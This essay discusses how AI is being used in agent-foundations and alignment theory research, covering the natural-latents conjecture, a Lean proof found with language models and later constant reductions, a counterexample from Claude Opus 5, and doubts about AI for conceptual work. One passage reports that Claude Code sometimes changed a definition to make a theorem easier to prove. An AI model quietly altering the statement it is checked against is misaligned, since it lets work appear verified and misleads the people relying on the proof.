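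Some questions about the four primitives have reached this stage. For example, the Alignment Research Center has turned part of its no-coincidence principle into a precise conjecture about circuits. A slightly stricter version would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a well-known question in complexity theory. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to automate alignment theory research, expects that people or methods from other areas of complexity theory could settle such conjectures.

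The clearest case of AI helping with one of the four notions concerns natural latents. Suppose a mirror fogs up, and someone gets goosebumps, below roughly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the person's skin from the mirror. We can learn about as much about the temperature from the mirror as from the skin, but we can't learn its exact value from either. We then call the temperature a stochastic natural latent. Whether it is cold enough for fog is a deterministic natural latent, because we can read its value from either the mirror or the skin. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by at most a constant factor.

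After four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They also mentioned the result in the background to their main paper on natural latents. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof that nobody could repair. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reported a long numerical search that found no counterexample.

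A new proof followed in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its constant was 1,771, which is too large to be much use. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, the proof guarantees only that the errors for the deterministic latent are at most 1.77 bits, and a yes-or-no concept has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Other people and their AI systems soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. Experiments suggest that the true value of the constant is about 2. The proof is so unwieldy that it came without a version in ordinary prose, and Lorell still wants a simpler proof that people can understand.

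The discussion of the proof also shows how provers can help choose which statement to prove. One commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must explain the connection between the two parts at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits, but any deterministic latent that meets the condition has an error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. As the stochastic latent reveals X more rarely, this ratio grows without limit. The commenter accepted the counterexample and began looking for a weaker version of the theorem.

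*My decomposition of the alignment problem* recommends treating each proposed requirement as open to revision if a counterexample turns up. AI can speed this up by testing candidates, but it is less clear that it can produce good ones. A theorem prover can't settle what a logical counterfactual is, because there is no statement to prove.

A computer-checked proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, according to a Manifund funding proposal for translating AI safety conjectures into Lean. The proposal recommends that people write the statements themselves, which works well when a statement is much shorter than its proof.

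People who use AI for more conceptual work have been less enthusiastic. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a colleague of Lorell's writes that language models are good at finding known facts and at coding, but almost always useless for anything novel. Someone still testing the newest models replied that these were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too soon to judge them on novel work.

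Several groups think finding the right question is the harder part of research. Anthropic (2026) made this point in a newsletter item on First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI in mathematics. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, although it predicts that machines will eventually learn this judgment. Wentworth doubts that people can delegate this judgment before they understand the problem themselves. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some in green ink and some in transparent ink.

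Researchers are now testing this. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Gillen announces a group that includes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, and says they joined partly to use AI to speed up their work. Their projects include understanding concepts and finding better foundations for game theory, so they mostly need definitions. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help. He also thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

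*Agent foundations* (2025) points out that once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking their answers against the world. A good definition of agency might do the same. According to the essay, Archimedes probably could not have worked out the theory of computation, even though he was surrounded by people who could calculate, because he lacked the relevant experience. If agency is similar, the experience researchers are now gaining with trained AI systems may let them define it.
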